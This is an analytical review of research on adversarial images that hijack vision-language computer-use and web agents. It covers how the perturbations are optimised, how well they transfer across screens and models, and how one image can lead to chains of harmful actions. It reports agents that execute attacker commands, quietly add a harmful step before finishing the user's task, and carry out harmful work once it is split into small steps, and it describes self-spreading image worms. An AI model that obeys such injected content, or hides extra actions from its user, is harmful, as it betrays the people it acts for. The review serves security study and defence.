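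A search like this could get stuck at an altered image that doesn't work but that no small change improves. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but nearly all worked about equally well for the attacker, so the starting point mattered little. The networks in this experiment recognized handwritten digits and small photos, so the result may not carry over to vision-language models. However, Aichberger and colleagues did reach their target in all the single-screen attacks they report.

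### When the search stops

Aichberger and colleagues stopped altering the image only when the model gave every token of the target text a probability above 99%, given the correct earlier tokens. The threshold needs to be high because one wrong token can ruin a command, and each additional token raises the chance of an error.

The researchers' shorter target had 33 tokens, and the longer one had 52. Each token's probability had to exceed 99%, so the model would write the whole shorter text with a probability of at least 0.99³³, or 72%, and the longer one with a probability of at least 59%. A threshold of 90% per token would have lowered these minimums to 3% and 0.4%.

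These figures apply when the model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities. Many developers lower a setting called the temperature to make the choice less random and the agent more predictable. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its original probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding). A token with a probability of 99% is always the most likely one, so greedy decoding reproduces both target texts without a mistake. Low temperatures therefore also help an attacker predict what the agent will write.

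### The test on a Windows agent

The researchers tested their patches in Windows Agent Arena, which contains 154 computer tasks in 12 categories, such as web browsing, file management and text editing. They used its standard agent with OmniParser as the screen parser and, as the model, the 11-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision trained to follow instructions. All the experiments ran on one machine with eight data-centre graphics cards, and the evaluations took about 300 hours. That much computing is expensive for a hobbyist but not for a criminal group that can rent such a machine.

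In the desktop setting, the patch was in the middle of a wallpaper that the researchers generated with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. In the social media setting, it was the picture in a randomly chosen post on Bluesky. For each setting, they collected 24 screenshots with different icon positions on the desktop or different posts further down the feed. They used 12 to prepare patches and kept the other 12 for testing. They divided 24 harmless user requests the same way, with one request from each category in each half.

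Some of the new requests were similar to the old ones. For example, both halves include a request to set a timer and one to count the days between two dates. This overlap matters little for the patches in this section, because the researchers prepared each patch with a single request and a single screenshot.

The 33-token target was the command meant to fill the computer's memory, and the 52-token target was the visit to a pornographic website. There was one patch for each target in each of the two settings, four in total.

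A trial counted as successful only if the model's output matched the target text exactly, the criterion Bailey and colleagues had used for their fixed sentence. But even an exact copy of a command may not do what the attacker wants. The memory command, as printed, adds text to a file, so if it ran correctly, it would fill the disk rather than the memory. Liu, Sun and colleagues avoided this uncertainty in their later study by counting an attack as successful only if the files, settings or services on the test computer had changed.

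### Results on a single screen

The search met its 99% criterion within 600 steps in the desktop setting and within 3,000 in the social media setting. This is somewhat surprising, because the wallpaper patch faded towards its corners, which left much less room for change. However, the social media page was busier and its patch was slightly smaller.

The table shows the share of trials in which the model wrote the exact target text.

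| Setting and target | Same request, same screen | New requests, same screen, temperature 0 | New requests, same screen, temperature 1 | Same request, new screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory command | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Desktop, website | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Social media, memory command | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Social media, website | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 |

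Every patch worked every time with the request and screen that the researchers had used to prepare it, even at a temperature of 1. They sampled five answers for each patch at this temperature, and the model wrote the target text perfectly in all 20 answers. If every token had had a probability of only just 99%, the chance of this would have been about one in 5,000, so most tokens were probably well above the threshold when the search stopped.

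The patches also worked on many requests that the researchers hadn't used, with success rates between 0.31 and 1.00. A user's request is only a sentence or two in a text of several thousand tokens, so a new one leaves most of the model's input unchanged. The average over the four patches was 0.82 at temperature 0 and 0.44 at temperature 1. A small drop in each token's probability may be enough to explain the low rates at temperature 1. If each token's probability in the website target fell from 99% to 98%, the model would write all 52 tokens correctly only 35% of the time. At temperature 0, however, the attack fails only if a wrong token becomes the most likely one at some point, so some requests must have disrupted it more seriously.

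On the desktop, attacks using the shorter memory command carried over to new requests better than those using the longer website command, but on social media they did worse, so length alone doesn't determine how well an attack carries over. With only one patch for each combination, chance could account for the difference.

All four patches failed completely on new screens. Moving the desktop icons or changing the other posts in the feed stopped the model from writing the target text, even though the patch was still fully visible in the same place and the user's request was the same. The search had found pixel changes that worked in combination with the rest of one particular screen, and its objective didn't reward changes that would work on others. Aichberger and colleagues suggest defences that would disrupt that combination, such as random cropping or blurring of the screenshot.

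A real attacker would have little use for a patch like this, because they would have to know where every icon on the victim's desktop was. The researchers therefore made other patches using many requests and screens at once.

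## Whether the same image works on other screens and other models

An attacker who publishes an altered image can't choose what users will ask, what else will be on their screens or which model will process the image. An attack transfers if it still works when some of these conditions differ from those it was prepared under. To make an image transfer, attackers usually prepare it on many examples at once, so that its effect doesn't depend on the details of a single screen.

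Aichberger and colleagues call the results universal patches. In each setting, they combined their 12 preparation requests with their 12 preparation screens and looked for one change δ that worked for all 144 pairs:

minimise the average of −log P(y | p, q(s + δ)) over all pairs of p and s

Working through all 144 pairs of input text and screenshot before every step would be slow, so the program drew eight pairs at random, took one step that lowered the average loss on those eight, and drew eight more. It stopped once every token of the target text had a probability above 99% for all eight pairs in a batch.

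The table shows how often the model then wrote the exact target text. In each cell, the first figure is for temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and the second for temperature 1.

| Setting and target | Same requests and screens | New requests and screens | New requests, screens and parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, memory command | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.36 |
| Desktop, website | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.24 |
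| Social media, memory command | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.75 | 0.62 / 0.29 |
| Social media, website | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.84 | 0.98 / 0.71 |

### New requests

Of these conditions, the user's request is the easiest for an attacker to deal with. When Aichberger and colleagues changed only the requests, the universal patches succeeded in 87% to 94% of trials at temperature 1, compared with 90% to 93% for the requests used to prepare the patches. Preparing them with 12 requests, each for a different kind of task, such as setting a timer or changing a font, apparently provided enough variety for the patches to work on new requests.

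*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with jailbreak images, which make a model answer harmful requests that its developers trained it to refuse. In one version of the attack, tested on an open model from Meta, an image prepared with a single request drew harmful answers to 27.5% of new requests. The rate rose to 53.8% with ten preparation requests but was no higher with twenty (51.3%).

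Unusual wording doesn't protect a user much either. Han and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rewrite each request in 30 ways without changing its goal. The browser clicked the attacker's listing in 94.1% of trials with the original requests and 89.8% with the rewritten ones.

### New screens

The patches that Aichberger and colleagues prepared on a single screen never worked on another, so the universal patches are a large improvement. New screens still lowered success rates more than new requests did. On social media, the memory command's success rate at temperature 1 fell from 0.90 to 0.77 when only the screens changed.

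But these new screens differed little from the old ones. The patch's position and size stayed the same, and only the desktop icons or the other posts changed. This is realistic for a wallpaper, which stays where it is, but not for a picture in a feed or a list of search results. Liu, Sun and colleagues also prepared and displayed their patch at one fixed position, which they could do because they controlled the page.

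Zhang and colleagues tested Aichberger and colleagues' method on pages where both the image's position and its surroundings changed. They followed the original procedure, making 12 screenshots by hand for each image. The models wrote the attacker's text in only 6% to 11% of trials on average, depending on the model. This suggests that Aichberger and colleagues' figures apply mainly to images with a fixed place on the screen. It doesn't show that those figures were wrong, because Zhang and colleagues used different models, sites and target texts.

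### Chameleon: preparing an image on thousands of pages

Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, Chameleon, for images whose position the attacker can't predict. They first published it in September 2025. Preparing such an image requires a large number of realistic pages, and collecting them by hand would take too long. Chameleon generates them:

1. GPT-4o turns the source code of a real site into a template that keeps the layout and style but replaces pictures, titles and prices with placeholders. The attacker checks the result and asks for corrections over several rounds.
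2. A program collects real items from the site, more than 5,000 per site on average.
3. For each step of the search, a program fills the template with random items, puts the attacker's image somewhere among them and takes a screenshot.
4. Another model writes a request that a user might plausibly make on that page.

Even with these pages, the results were sometimes poor. The researchers noticed that in unsuccessful trials, the model's attention was spread across the page instead of being concentrated on the altered image. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. Chameleon includes them in the loss:

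total loss = loss on the target text + 0.3 × (average attention outside the image ÷ average attention inside it)

The second term adds 0.15 to the loss if the parts of the altered image receive twice as much attention on average as the rest of the screen, and 0.6 if they receive half as much. The search therefore favours pixel changes that draw the model's attention to the image.

The researchers tested Chameleon on imitations of six sites, including Amazon and NetEase Cloud Music, a Chinese music service. Each site had 1,200 combinations of page and request. A trial succeeded only if the model wrote the exact command to open the attacker's web address.

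| Model | Aichberger and colleagues' method | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 11.1% | 50.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the generated pages. Replacing them with 100 hand-collected screenshots lowered the rate for OS-Atlas from 32.6% to 16.7%, while removing the attention term lowered it only to 28.0%.

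Chameleon failed in most trials on three of the four models, and its success rate ranged from 8% to 77% depending on the site. The exact-match criterion may understate the attack's success, since it counted an address with an extra "www" as a failure. But the same program generated the pages used to prepare the attack and the pages used to test it, although with different pictures and requests. Real sites may contain things the templates leave out, so the attack could do worse there.

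### WebMirage: getting the agent to click the right item

Chameleon always tries to make the model output the same text. This suits an attacker who wants the agent to open a particular address, but it is less suitable for a seller who wants the agent to click on their product. Many agents label the items on a page and have the model answer with a label, so the seller might need the model to output "click 3" on one page and "click 7" on the next.

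WebMirage (Han et al., October 2026) develops its attack image using role slots, which are places on a page that serve the same purpose and are about the same size, such as the product cards in a grid of search results. At each step of the search for an effective image, a program chooses a slot for the attacker's image, fills the others with similar pictures, and rebuilds the list of labelled items. It then sets the target to whichever label the attacker's image has received. The finished image therefore has to make the model choose the product and write whatever label the product has.

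WebMirage also targets only the words in the agent's answer that determine the action. A program identifies these words by analysing the agent's code. This reduced the average target from 88 tokens to 9.5. The search then finished after an average of 441 passes through the preparation examples, whereas with the full answers as targets it hadn't finished after 1,500.

The researchers tested the attack on 2,250 tasks across 13 public websites and a test shop. On the public sites, they swapped in the altered image inside their own browser, so no real customer saw it. They included only tasks in which the agent worked correctly and chose a different item without the attack. With the attack, the agent clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of trials on average, compared with 17.4% for Chameleon, the strongest of the three earlier attacks they tried.

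This comparison put Chameleon at a disadvantage. Han and colleagues replaced its fixed web address with a fixed label, which can belong to the wrong item when the page changes. They also let each colour value change by at most 16, while Zhang and colleagues had allowed 32. The gap shows how much adjusting the target to each page helps, but it exaggerates Chameleon's weakness at the task it was designed for.

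The 91.9% figure also comes from tests on page arrangements that the researchers had used in preparation, with an attacker who had the model's weights and the agent's code. New arrangements reduced the attack's success rate surprisingly little. Against the agent SeeAct, it fell by 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points on retail, accommodation and tutoring sites and by 5.2 to 8.1 points on home-service sites.

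In a stricter test, Han and colleagues used 420 retail tasks in which four products suited the request. With three unfamiliar products next to the attacker's, the attack succeeded in 91.4% of trials. Three shifts of position lowered the rate to 85.6%, and changing the neighbouring products as well lowered it to 80.0%. Moving the image therefore reduced the attack's success more than changing its neighbours did, but not nearly enough to be a reliable defence.

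The attacker's product has to be relevant to the request. When it was visible but unrelated, agents chose it in only 1.8% to 3.0% of cases. A seller of office chairs could use WebMirage to influence the office-supplies agent when it is shopping for a chair, but probably not when it is shopping for printer paper.

### A different screen parser

An attacker who doesn't know which screen parser the agent uses has to make an image that works with different boxes and descriptions.

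Aichberger and colleagues prepared their universal patches with OmniParser, then replaced it with a combination of GroundingDINO and TesseractOCR. The success rates on new requests and screens fell to between 0.40 and 0.98 at temperature 0 and between 0.24 and 0.71 at temperature 1 (first table in this section). They expect that preparing the patches with several parsers would improve the results, but they didn't test this.

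The effects of a new parser and new screens can add up. With the desktop memory command and familiar requests at temperature 0, the new parser alone lowered the attack's success rate from 1.00 to 0.78, and new screens lowered it further to 0.60. The success rate of the social media website patch hardly fell at temperature 0. Each combination had only one patch, so it is hard to say why the results differed. Changing the parser may give an agent's owner some protection, but an attack that still works four times out of ten is a serious problem.

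### Later steps in a task

An agent may already have opened several windows and taken notes before it sees the altered image, so the model also receives text that the attacker couldn't have known in advance. Attackers can account for this by varying the text while preparing the image. Zhang and colleagues added between zero and ten random earlier actions to each example, while Han and colleagues had GPT-4o invent plausible ones.

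Aichberger and colleagues don't appear to have varied the agent's memory when they prepared their patches. To test later steps, they let the agent navigate from the desktop to Bluesky. They then inserted the patch into their collection of Bluesky screenshots and gave these to the model along with the agent's actual notes.

| Target | Familiar screens | New screens |
|---|---|---|
| Memory command | 1.00 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.45 |
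| Website | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.42 / 0.38 |

The first figure is again for temperature 0 and the second for temperature 1. The researchers describe the patches as robust, but the same patches had succeeded every time on new screens at temperature 0 when the agent saw them on its first step, so earlier steps matter quite a lot unless the attacker prepares for them.

These figures are also less certain than the others. At temperature 1, the agent reached the site in only one of five runs, so the results probably depend on a single set of notes. The results at lower temperatures are more relevant, because an agent that rarely completes its task is of little use.

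Zhang and colleagues also ran one complete test in which an agent based on UI-TARS controlled a browser. They asked it to open the first recommended playlist on a local copy of NetEase Cloud Music. The agent opened the playlist when the page contained the original picture, but opened the attacker's promotional site when the page contained the altered one. This shows that the attack can work outside prepared screenshots, but not how often it works.

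### Other models with public weights

If attackers know that their victims use one of several open-weight models, they can prepare a single image for all of those models. Aichberger and colleagues did this with three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision: the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction training, and the 90-billion-parameter model with it. Their wallpaper patch made each model write the memory command in 91% to 97% of trials at temperature 1, including on new requests and screens.

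Every additional kind of variation made the search longer:

| What the patch had to work on | Desktop | Social media |
|---|---|---|
| One request and one screen | up to 600 steps | up to 3,000 steps |
| 12 requests and 12 screens | up to 20,000 steps | up to 28,000 steps |
| The same, on three models | about 74,000 steps | not tested |

Each step for a universal patch also used eight pairs instead of one, so the desktop version for a single model needed up to about 270 times as many calculations as the patch for one screen. This is a lot of computation, but the attacker does it only once and can then distribute the image as widely as they like.

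The patch for three models failed on the fourth version of Llama 3.2 Vision, which has 90 billion parameters but no training to follow instructions. The patch made the command slightly more likely, but the model never wrote it on any screen or at any temperature, even though the researchers had prepared the patch on the model most closely related to it.

Other attacks have carried over to related models. OS-Atlas and UI-TARS are both versions of Qwen2-VL that their developers trained further for operating screens. On one site, a Chameleon image prepared on Qwen2-VL succeeded in 14% of trials on OS-Atlas, and one prepared on OS-Atlas succeeded in 19% on Qwen2-VL. No image transferred in either direction between these models and LLaVA, which has a different design and training data.

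WebMirage transferred much better. Between closely related models, such as Phi-3 Vision and its successor Phi-3.5 Vision, the agent still clicked the attacker's item in 81.2% to 93.5% of trials. The rate was only 4.5% to 23.8% between different model families.

The attacks' different goals probably explain part of the difference. Aichberger and colleagues' patch has to make a model write 33 tokens without a mistake, and an unfamiliar model could write something else at any of them. WebMirage needs fewer than ten tokens on average, and it only has to influence a choice between products that all suit the request.

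An image can also make a model more likely to produce the attacker's command without reliably making the agent carry it out. Han and colleagues tested an image prepared on Phi-3 Vision against LLaVA 1.5. The average probability of each token in the attacker's command rose from about 28% to 41%, but the browser carried out the click in only 4.5% of trials. If a study measured only probabilities, this result could easily be mistaken for successful transfer.

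Images made to attack one version of an open model may therefore still work after a company upgrades to the next version. Switching to a different model family offers more protection, but only until an attacker makes an image for that family too.

### Closed models

To attack an agent that runs on Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini, attackers have to prepare their images on other models and hope the images also work on the target. Researchers have reported very different results, partly because they tried to make the models do different things.

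The most extensive negative results come from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Using more than 40 open-weight models, they tried to make jailbreak images that would also work on models not used to prepare them. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimization steps, but none worked on a different model, even one with the same image-processing component or the same language model. An image prepared on eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

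Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer where it should be easier, between models that had started out identical and differed only in some additional training data. Claude 3 Opus scored the models' answers on how harmful and useful they were. An image made for one model raised the scores of the related models from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was made for. An image prepared on eight very similar models worked almost perfectly on a ninth, except when the ninth had gone through a different sequence of training stages.

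This exception matters to companies that adapt an open model and keep their version private. An attacker could train several variants of the same public model and prepare a single image against all of them. The results suggest that this might work if the variants are similar enough, but Schaeffer and colleagues had no precise way to measure similarity.

Rando and colleagues also report that their jailbreak images didn't transfer to other models, and that some stopped working after a small change to the same model. The model converts each image into a fixed set of tokens. An attacker can't calculate the gradient through this step, so the researchers used approximations of it. With one approximation in place, their images worked for 70.0% of requests, but they worked for none when the model converted the images normally. With another approximation, the same change lowered the success rate from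 71.3% to 47.5%.

Neither study rules out transfer to closed models. Schaeffer and colleagues say such attacks may exist, and they tested only models with public weights.

More recent studies do report success against closed models, but usually at a different task. The attacker alters one picture, such as a panda, until several public image models process it much as they would a second picture, such as a dog. The attacker then asks a closed model to describe the altered picture. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered panda as a dog. They also described elephants in an altered picture of a pizza. The attack worked less well on a waterbird that was meant to look like scissors, where the models' descriptions only moved towards metal or scissor-like shapes.

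Success rates are high even for recent models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which include vision-language models.) *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (October 2026) reports an average of 66.7% across five closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with 1,000 pairs of pictures per model. The best earlier method averaged 45.2%.

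An attacker may not need to calculate a new change for every picture. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes a single perturbation that can be added to many pictures to steer a model towards the same target. It was tested on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which are now old.

These findings are compatible with the earlier failures. To make a model mistake a panda for a dog, an attacker has to change what the model recognizes in the picture. Models from different companies have probably learned to recognize dogs in similar ways, so the same pixel changes can mislead several of them. A jailbreak or a hijack requires the model to write particular words, and the pixel changes that cause this seem to depend much more on the individual model.

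The newest success rates therefore concern descriptions of images, not clicks or commands. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), another study of transfer to leading models, cautions that its rates don't mean every model or application is equally vulnerable. It adds that a company can update a closed model at any time, which may change the results. No published test appears to show an image of this kind making an agent on a current closed model carry out an attacker's command. This is only weak reassurance, since a criminal who had managed it would have little reason to publish.

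A false description could still mislead a shopping agent. If Claude mistook a photo of a cheap office chair for the expensive one on the order list, the agent might buy the wrong chair without receiving a malicious command. It might notice the mistake from the title and price next to the photo. GPT-4o apparently disregarded most of the false descriptions it received in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

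## How one screenshot leads to a chain of harmful actions

Most of the harm an agent could do takes more than one action. To copy a private key, for example, it has to open a terminal (a window for typed commands), type a command and press Enter. An attacker who controls only one image needs a way to make a single screenshot lead to the whole sequence. This could happen in at least five ways, some of which researchers have tested much more thoroughly than others.

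| How the chain arises | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The model writes the whole sequence in one answer | Demonstrated for the model's text |
| The first action opens the attacker's page, which supplies the next | First action demonstrated, the rest only proposed |
| The agent adds a harmful step and then continues the user's task | Demonstrated in individual runs |
| An image that stays in view acts at every step | Only proposed |
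| A hijacked agent passes the image to other agents | Simulated for chatting agents, only proposed for computer-use agents |

### From one image to several actions

Aichberger and colleagues design the image to make the model write the whole sequence of actions in one response. The sequence for opening a website has five actions: opening the browser, moving the pointer to the address bar, clicking, typing the address and pressing Enter. The model only has to see the image once, which is useful when the image is part of the wallpaper, because the browser window may cover it after the first action.

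The model writes all five actions before it can see the result of the first, and the pointer moves to a fixed position, so the sequence would probably fail if the browser opened slowly or in an unusual place. Aichberger and colleagues expect the method to work however complex the program is, but they tested only two short ones. At temperature 1, their threshold of 99% per token guarantees only a 13% chance that a 200-token program comes out without a mistake, though greedy decoding would still reproduce it perfectly.

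A short command can start a longer chain if it opens a page that belongs to the attacker. Aichberger and colleagues propose a series of such pages. Once the agent reaches the first one, the attacker no longer depends on a single patch and can fill the page with altered images, written instructions and buttons. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated only the first step, because their test on an imitation music site ended once the agent had opened the attacker's promotional site. The chain can fail at each further page, so if each page worked 80% of the time, a chain of four would succeed only 41% of the time.

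Sometimes the agent carries out the rest of the chain on its own. In Han and colleagues' experiments, the web agent SeeAct usually completed the remaining steps after choosing the attacker's listing, because they were already part of the user's task.

An image that stays on the screen could also influence the agent repeatedly, which could make a weak image more dangerous. Aichberger and colleagues' patches often worked when the agent first saw them several steps into a task, but the researchers don't report what happens when an agent sees the same patch more than once. If an image had a 20% chance of success with each screenshot, and the attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in five screenshots 67% of the time. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, since an image that fails on one screen will probably fail on a nearly identical one.

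### 600 attempts on test computers

*AgentHijack*, published by Liu, Sun and colleagues in September 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how far these chains get. It examines how often an altered image leads to a real change on the computer and, when it doesn't, where the attack fails.

They chose 15 harmful goals, five each for confidentiality, integrity and availability. These included adding the browser's cookies to a log file, overwriting a script that installs software, and switching off a script that synchronizes files. The altered image appeared on one of two types of page: a project page on GitHub Pages or a local copy of CSDN, a Chinese site where developers publish tutorials. The user gave the agent one of four harmless tasks:

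- writing a short "ready" note to a file
- recording a marker from the current page
- creating a work log
- recording which version of Python was installed

Combining the goals, pages and tasks gives 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 cases. The researchers ran each case once on each of five agents, for 600 runs. Two of the agents used general models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, connected to the computer through a simple adapter. The other three used Aguvis-7B, EvoCUA-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which are publicly available models for operating screens. The attacker had each model's weights and prepared separate images for each model.

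All four harmless tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which was also the first step of every harmful goal. This probably helped the attacker, because the agent had a legitimate reason to take that step. A request for a restaurant booking gives the agent no such reason, so the attack might work less well on everyday tasks, but the study can't show by how much.

Liu and colleagues measured success at three points:

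- **Text:** the model's answer contained the attacker's complete text. This happened in 507 of 600 cases, or 84.5%.
- **Action:** the action parser extracted the intended sequence, such as opening a terminal and entering the command. This happened in 282 cases, or 47.0%.
- **Real change:** a program found the intended change on the test computer afterwards. This happened in 122 cases, or 20.3%.

Dividing each total by the one before it suggests that 56% of the text successes led to the right action and 43% of those actions led to the intended change. However, the 56% isn't a strict conditional rate, because the researchers describe the text measurement in two ways. In the main text, they call it an offline result, meaning they obtained it from prepared screenshots before the live test, but in an appendix they define it as a share of the live runs.

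This difference affects how to interpret the loss between text and action. If the text was measured offline, some models may never have written the attacker's text in the live run, so the parser had nothing to reject. The researchers describe cases that support this reading, in which the model produced the text offline but only a single click or some other unrelated action in the live run. They suggest that the browser's rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes weakened the image's effect. A stricter parser wouldn't necessarily have caused the same loss.

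### Large differences between agents

The overall figure of 20.3% hides very different results for the five agents:

| Model | Attacker's text | Intended action | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |

The agent with Qwen3.5-4B accounted for 67 of the 122 real changes. Without it, the average would fall from 20.3% to 11.5%, so the average depends heavily on which agents it includes.

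UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the highest text rate and the lowest rate of real changes. It produced the attacker's text in all 120 cases and the intended action in 30, but never caused the intended change because it clicked in the wrong places, repeated actions and drifted away from the task. Its developers will presumably try to fix these errors, which would remove that protection. The true success rate may also be above zero. If the trials were independent, a rate of 2.5% would still produce no successes in 120 trials about one time in 20.

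The other agents tended to fail in different ways. Aguvis-7B often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser couldn't use. EvoCUA-8B kept inspecting the page instead of acting. The two Qwen models sometimes returned to the user's harmless task. Even when the parser extracted the right actions, the agent might type into the wrong window, do the steps in the wrong order or lack the necessary permission.

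None of these failures was a deliberate defence. An attacker who saw them in rehearsals could try to work around them, for example by choosing a target text closer to the agent's usual format. Han and colleagues got much better results by preparing their images for the part of the answer that the parser uses.

The larger Qwen model was less vulnerable than the smaller one at all three points. This is too little evidence to say that larger models are safer, since this was the only such pair and each model had its own images.

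Tests showed that the altered pixels caused the effect. Random patches didn't reliably produce the attacker's text, and ordinary pieces of web screenshots didn't trigger the attack. The image also had to be in exactly the right place. The position trials measured only the text, so moving the image stopped the attack before the parser ran. Such an image would probably stop working as soon as the agent scrolled the page, so it could hardly act at every step of a task.

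### A harmful step inside a finished task

In one run, the user asked the agent to install tmux, a program for managing several terminal sessions. The agent visited the page with the altered image and immediately opened a terminal with a keyboard shortcut. It entered the attacker's command, and the evaluation program confirmed that the command had copied a file into the attacker's folder on the same computer. The agent then went back to installing tmux.

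A user who checked only whether the agent was installing tmux would have noticed nothing wrong. Even someone watching the screen might have overlooked the extra command, because installing software normally involves opening a terminal.

Liu and colleagues report that this happened in some of the successful cases, but give no number. They recorded task completion separately and didn't combine it with the attack results, so it is unclear in how many of the 122 real changes the agent also finished the user's task. The tmux request wasn't one of the four harmless tasks in the main experiment, so this run shows that a hidden detour is possible, but not how common it is.

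### What matching text can't show

Many studies count an attack as successful when the model writes the text the attacker wanted. Aichberger and colleagues required an exact match. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of visual prompt injection in web agents, is less strict. It counts an attack as successful if the model's action is sufficiently similar in meaning to the attacker's intended action, or if the answer explicitly contains that action and the name of the button or field. Under the second condition, an answer that only discussed clicking a button might count as a success even if the agent did something else.

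No single factor would have converted such text rates into rates of real harm, even within Liu and colleagues' study. There were 24 real changes for every 100 text successes overall, but the ratio was 63 to 100 for Qwen3.5-4B, 8 to 100 for EvoCUA-8B and zero for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The UI-TARS result also shows that text rates can't reliably rank agents by risk.

Multiplying Aichberger and colleagues' results by 0.24 would therefore be a mistake. Their test agent directly executed any text in the right format, so fewer attacks may have failed between the model's answer and the action. Some could still have failed afterwards, for example if the browser opened too slowly. Their results show that an image can reliably control what the model writes, but how much harm this causes depends on the rest of the agent.

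A low rate of real actions can also make agents look safer than they are, since an attack may fail only because the attacker designed it badly. Han and colleagues retested earlier image attacks, counting only the actions that the browser carried out, and found low success rates. Their own attack, WebMirage, succeeded far more often.

### Why an agent may not stop partway

A long chain should give the agent several chances to notice that something is wrong. It could refuse when a suspicious page opens, or when it is about to run a command the user never mentioned. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, found that agents rarely use these later chances.

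The OS-BLIND benchmark contains 300 handwritten tasks in which the user's request is harmless but carrying it out causes harm. For example, the user might ask the agent to follow the instructions in an email that turns out to contain malware, or the agent might forward a document without noticing that it includes passwords. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73.0% of the tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 48.0%, while most of the other agents exceeded 90%. A task counted as a successful attack if the agent caused harm in at least one of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower.

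The researchers examined the 250 tasks without pop-ups to find out when agents refuse. The two Claude models nearly always refused at the first step or not at all. Each step after the fifth had only one or two refusals. The pattern was the same when the researchers rewrote the requests to be openly malicious.

Ding and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly acts when the model first sees a task and rarely acts later. Later refusals could also be rare even if the training worked equally well at every step, because a first-step refusal ends the task, leaving only the tasks whose danger the model can't recognize. However, a separate monitoring system often refused at the second or third step, so some of the danger was recognizable by then.

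Splitting a task into small steps can also hide its purpose. In some agents, one model divides the work and another operates the screen. The researchers selected 43 tasks that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had refused when working alone but had carried out as part of such a team. When they gave the model the original requests again, it caused harm in 27.9% of the tasks. The rate rose to 79.1% when they gave it the team's list of small steps instead. Asking the model to infer the user's goal from the list didn't help, since the inferred requests led to harm in 86.1% of the tasks.

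The planning model also refused more often when each instruction had to cover more of the task. It refused 5 of 80 tasks when each instruction covered at most two steps, and 15 when a single instruction covered the whole task.

These experiments didn't use adversarial perturbations, and both Claude models are now old. An altered image may also bypass refusals differently, by directly making the model write the attacker's command. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on the agent to stop a chain once it has begun. Opening a terminal, typing a line and pressing Enter are ordinary actions, and if the agent encounters an altered image at the sixth step, refusals are already rare by then.

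### Passing the image to other agents

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Aichberger and colleagues suggest that an altered image might spread in a similar way if hijacked agents reposted it on social media.

They showed that a patch in a social media post can make a model write a harmful command, which is one of the things a worm for computer-use agents would need. They claim, to the best of their knowledge, the "first demonstration" of such a worm, but they didn't demonstrate one. Neither of their two target texts makes the agent post anything, and no image travelled from one agent to another in their experiments. In the same paragraph as the claim, they leave a systematic study to future work.

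*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated an image spreading between agents, but these agents chatted with each other instead of operating computers. Most used LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model. Each agent had a short chat history and an album of up to ten recent pictures.

In every round, the program randomly paired the agents. One agent in each pair chose a picture from its album, wrote a question and sent both to its partner. The partner answered and added the picture to its own album. The attacker's image had to make an agent choose it from the album and make both agents write the attacker's text.

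The researchers describe the spread with an equation from the study of infectious diseases:

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)cₜ + ½βcₜ(1 − cₜ)

Here, cₜ is the share of agents that have the image in round t, β is the chance that an agent with the image passes it on when sending a picture to a partner that doesn't have it, and γ is the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round. The equation includes a factor of ½ because only half the agents send a picture in each round.

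The image keeps spreading if β, the rate at which agents pass it on, is more than twice γ, the rate at which they lose it. The share of agents that have it then approaches 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, it settles at 75%. If γ rises to 0.4, the image eventually disappears. A defence can therefore work without stopping every transmission, as long as agents lose the image quickly enough. Gu and colleagues didn't have a practical defence that achieved this.

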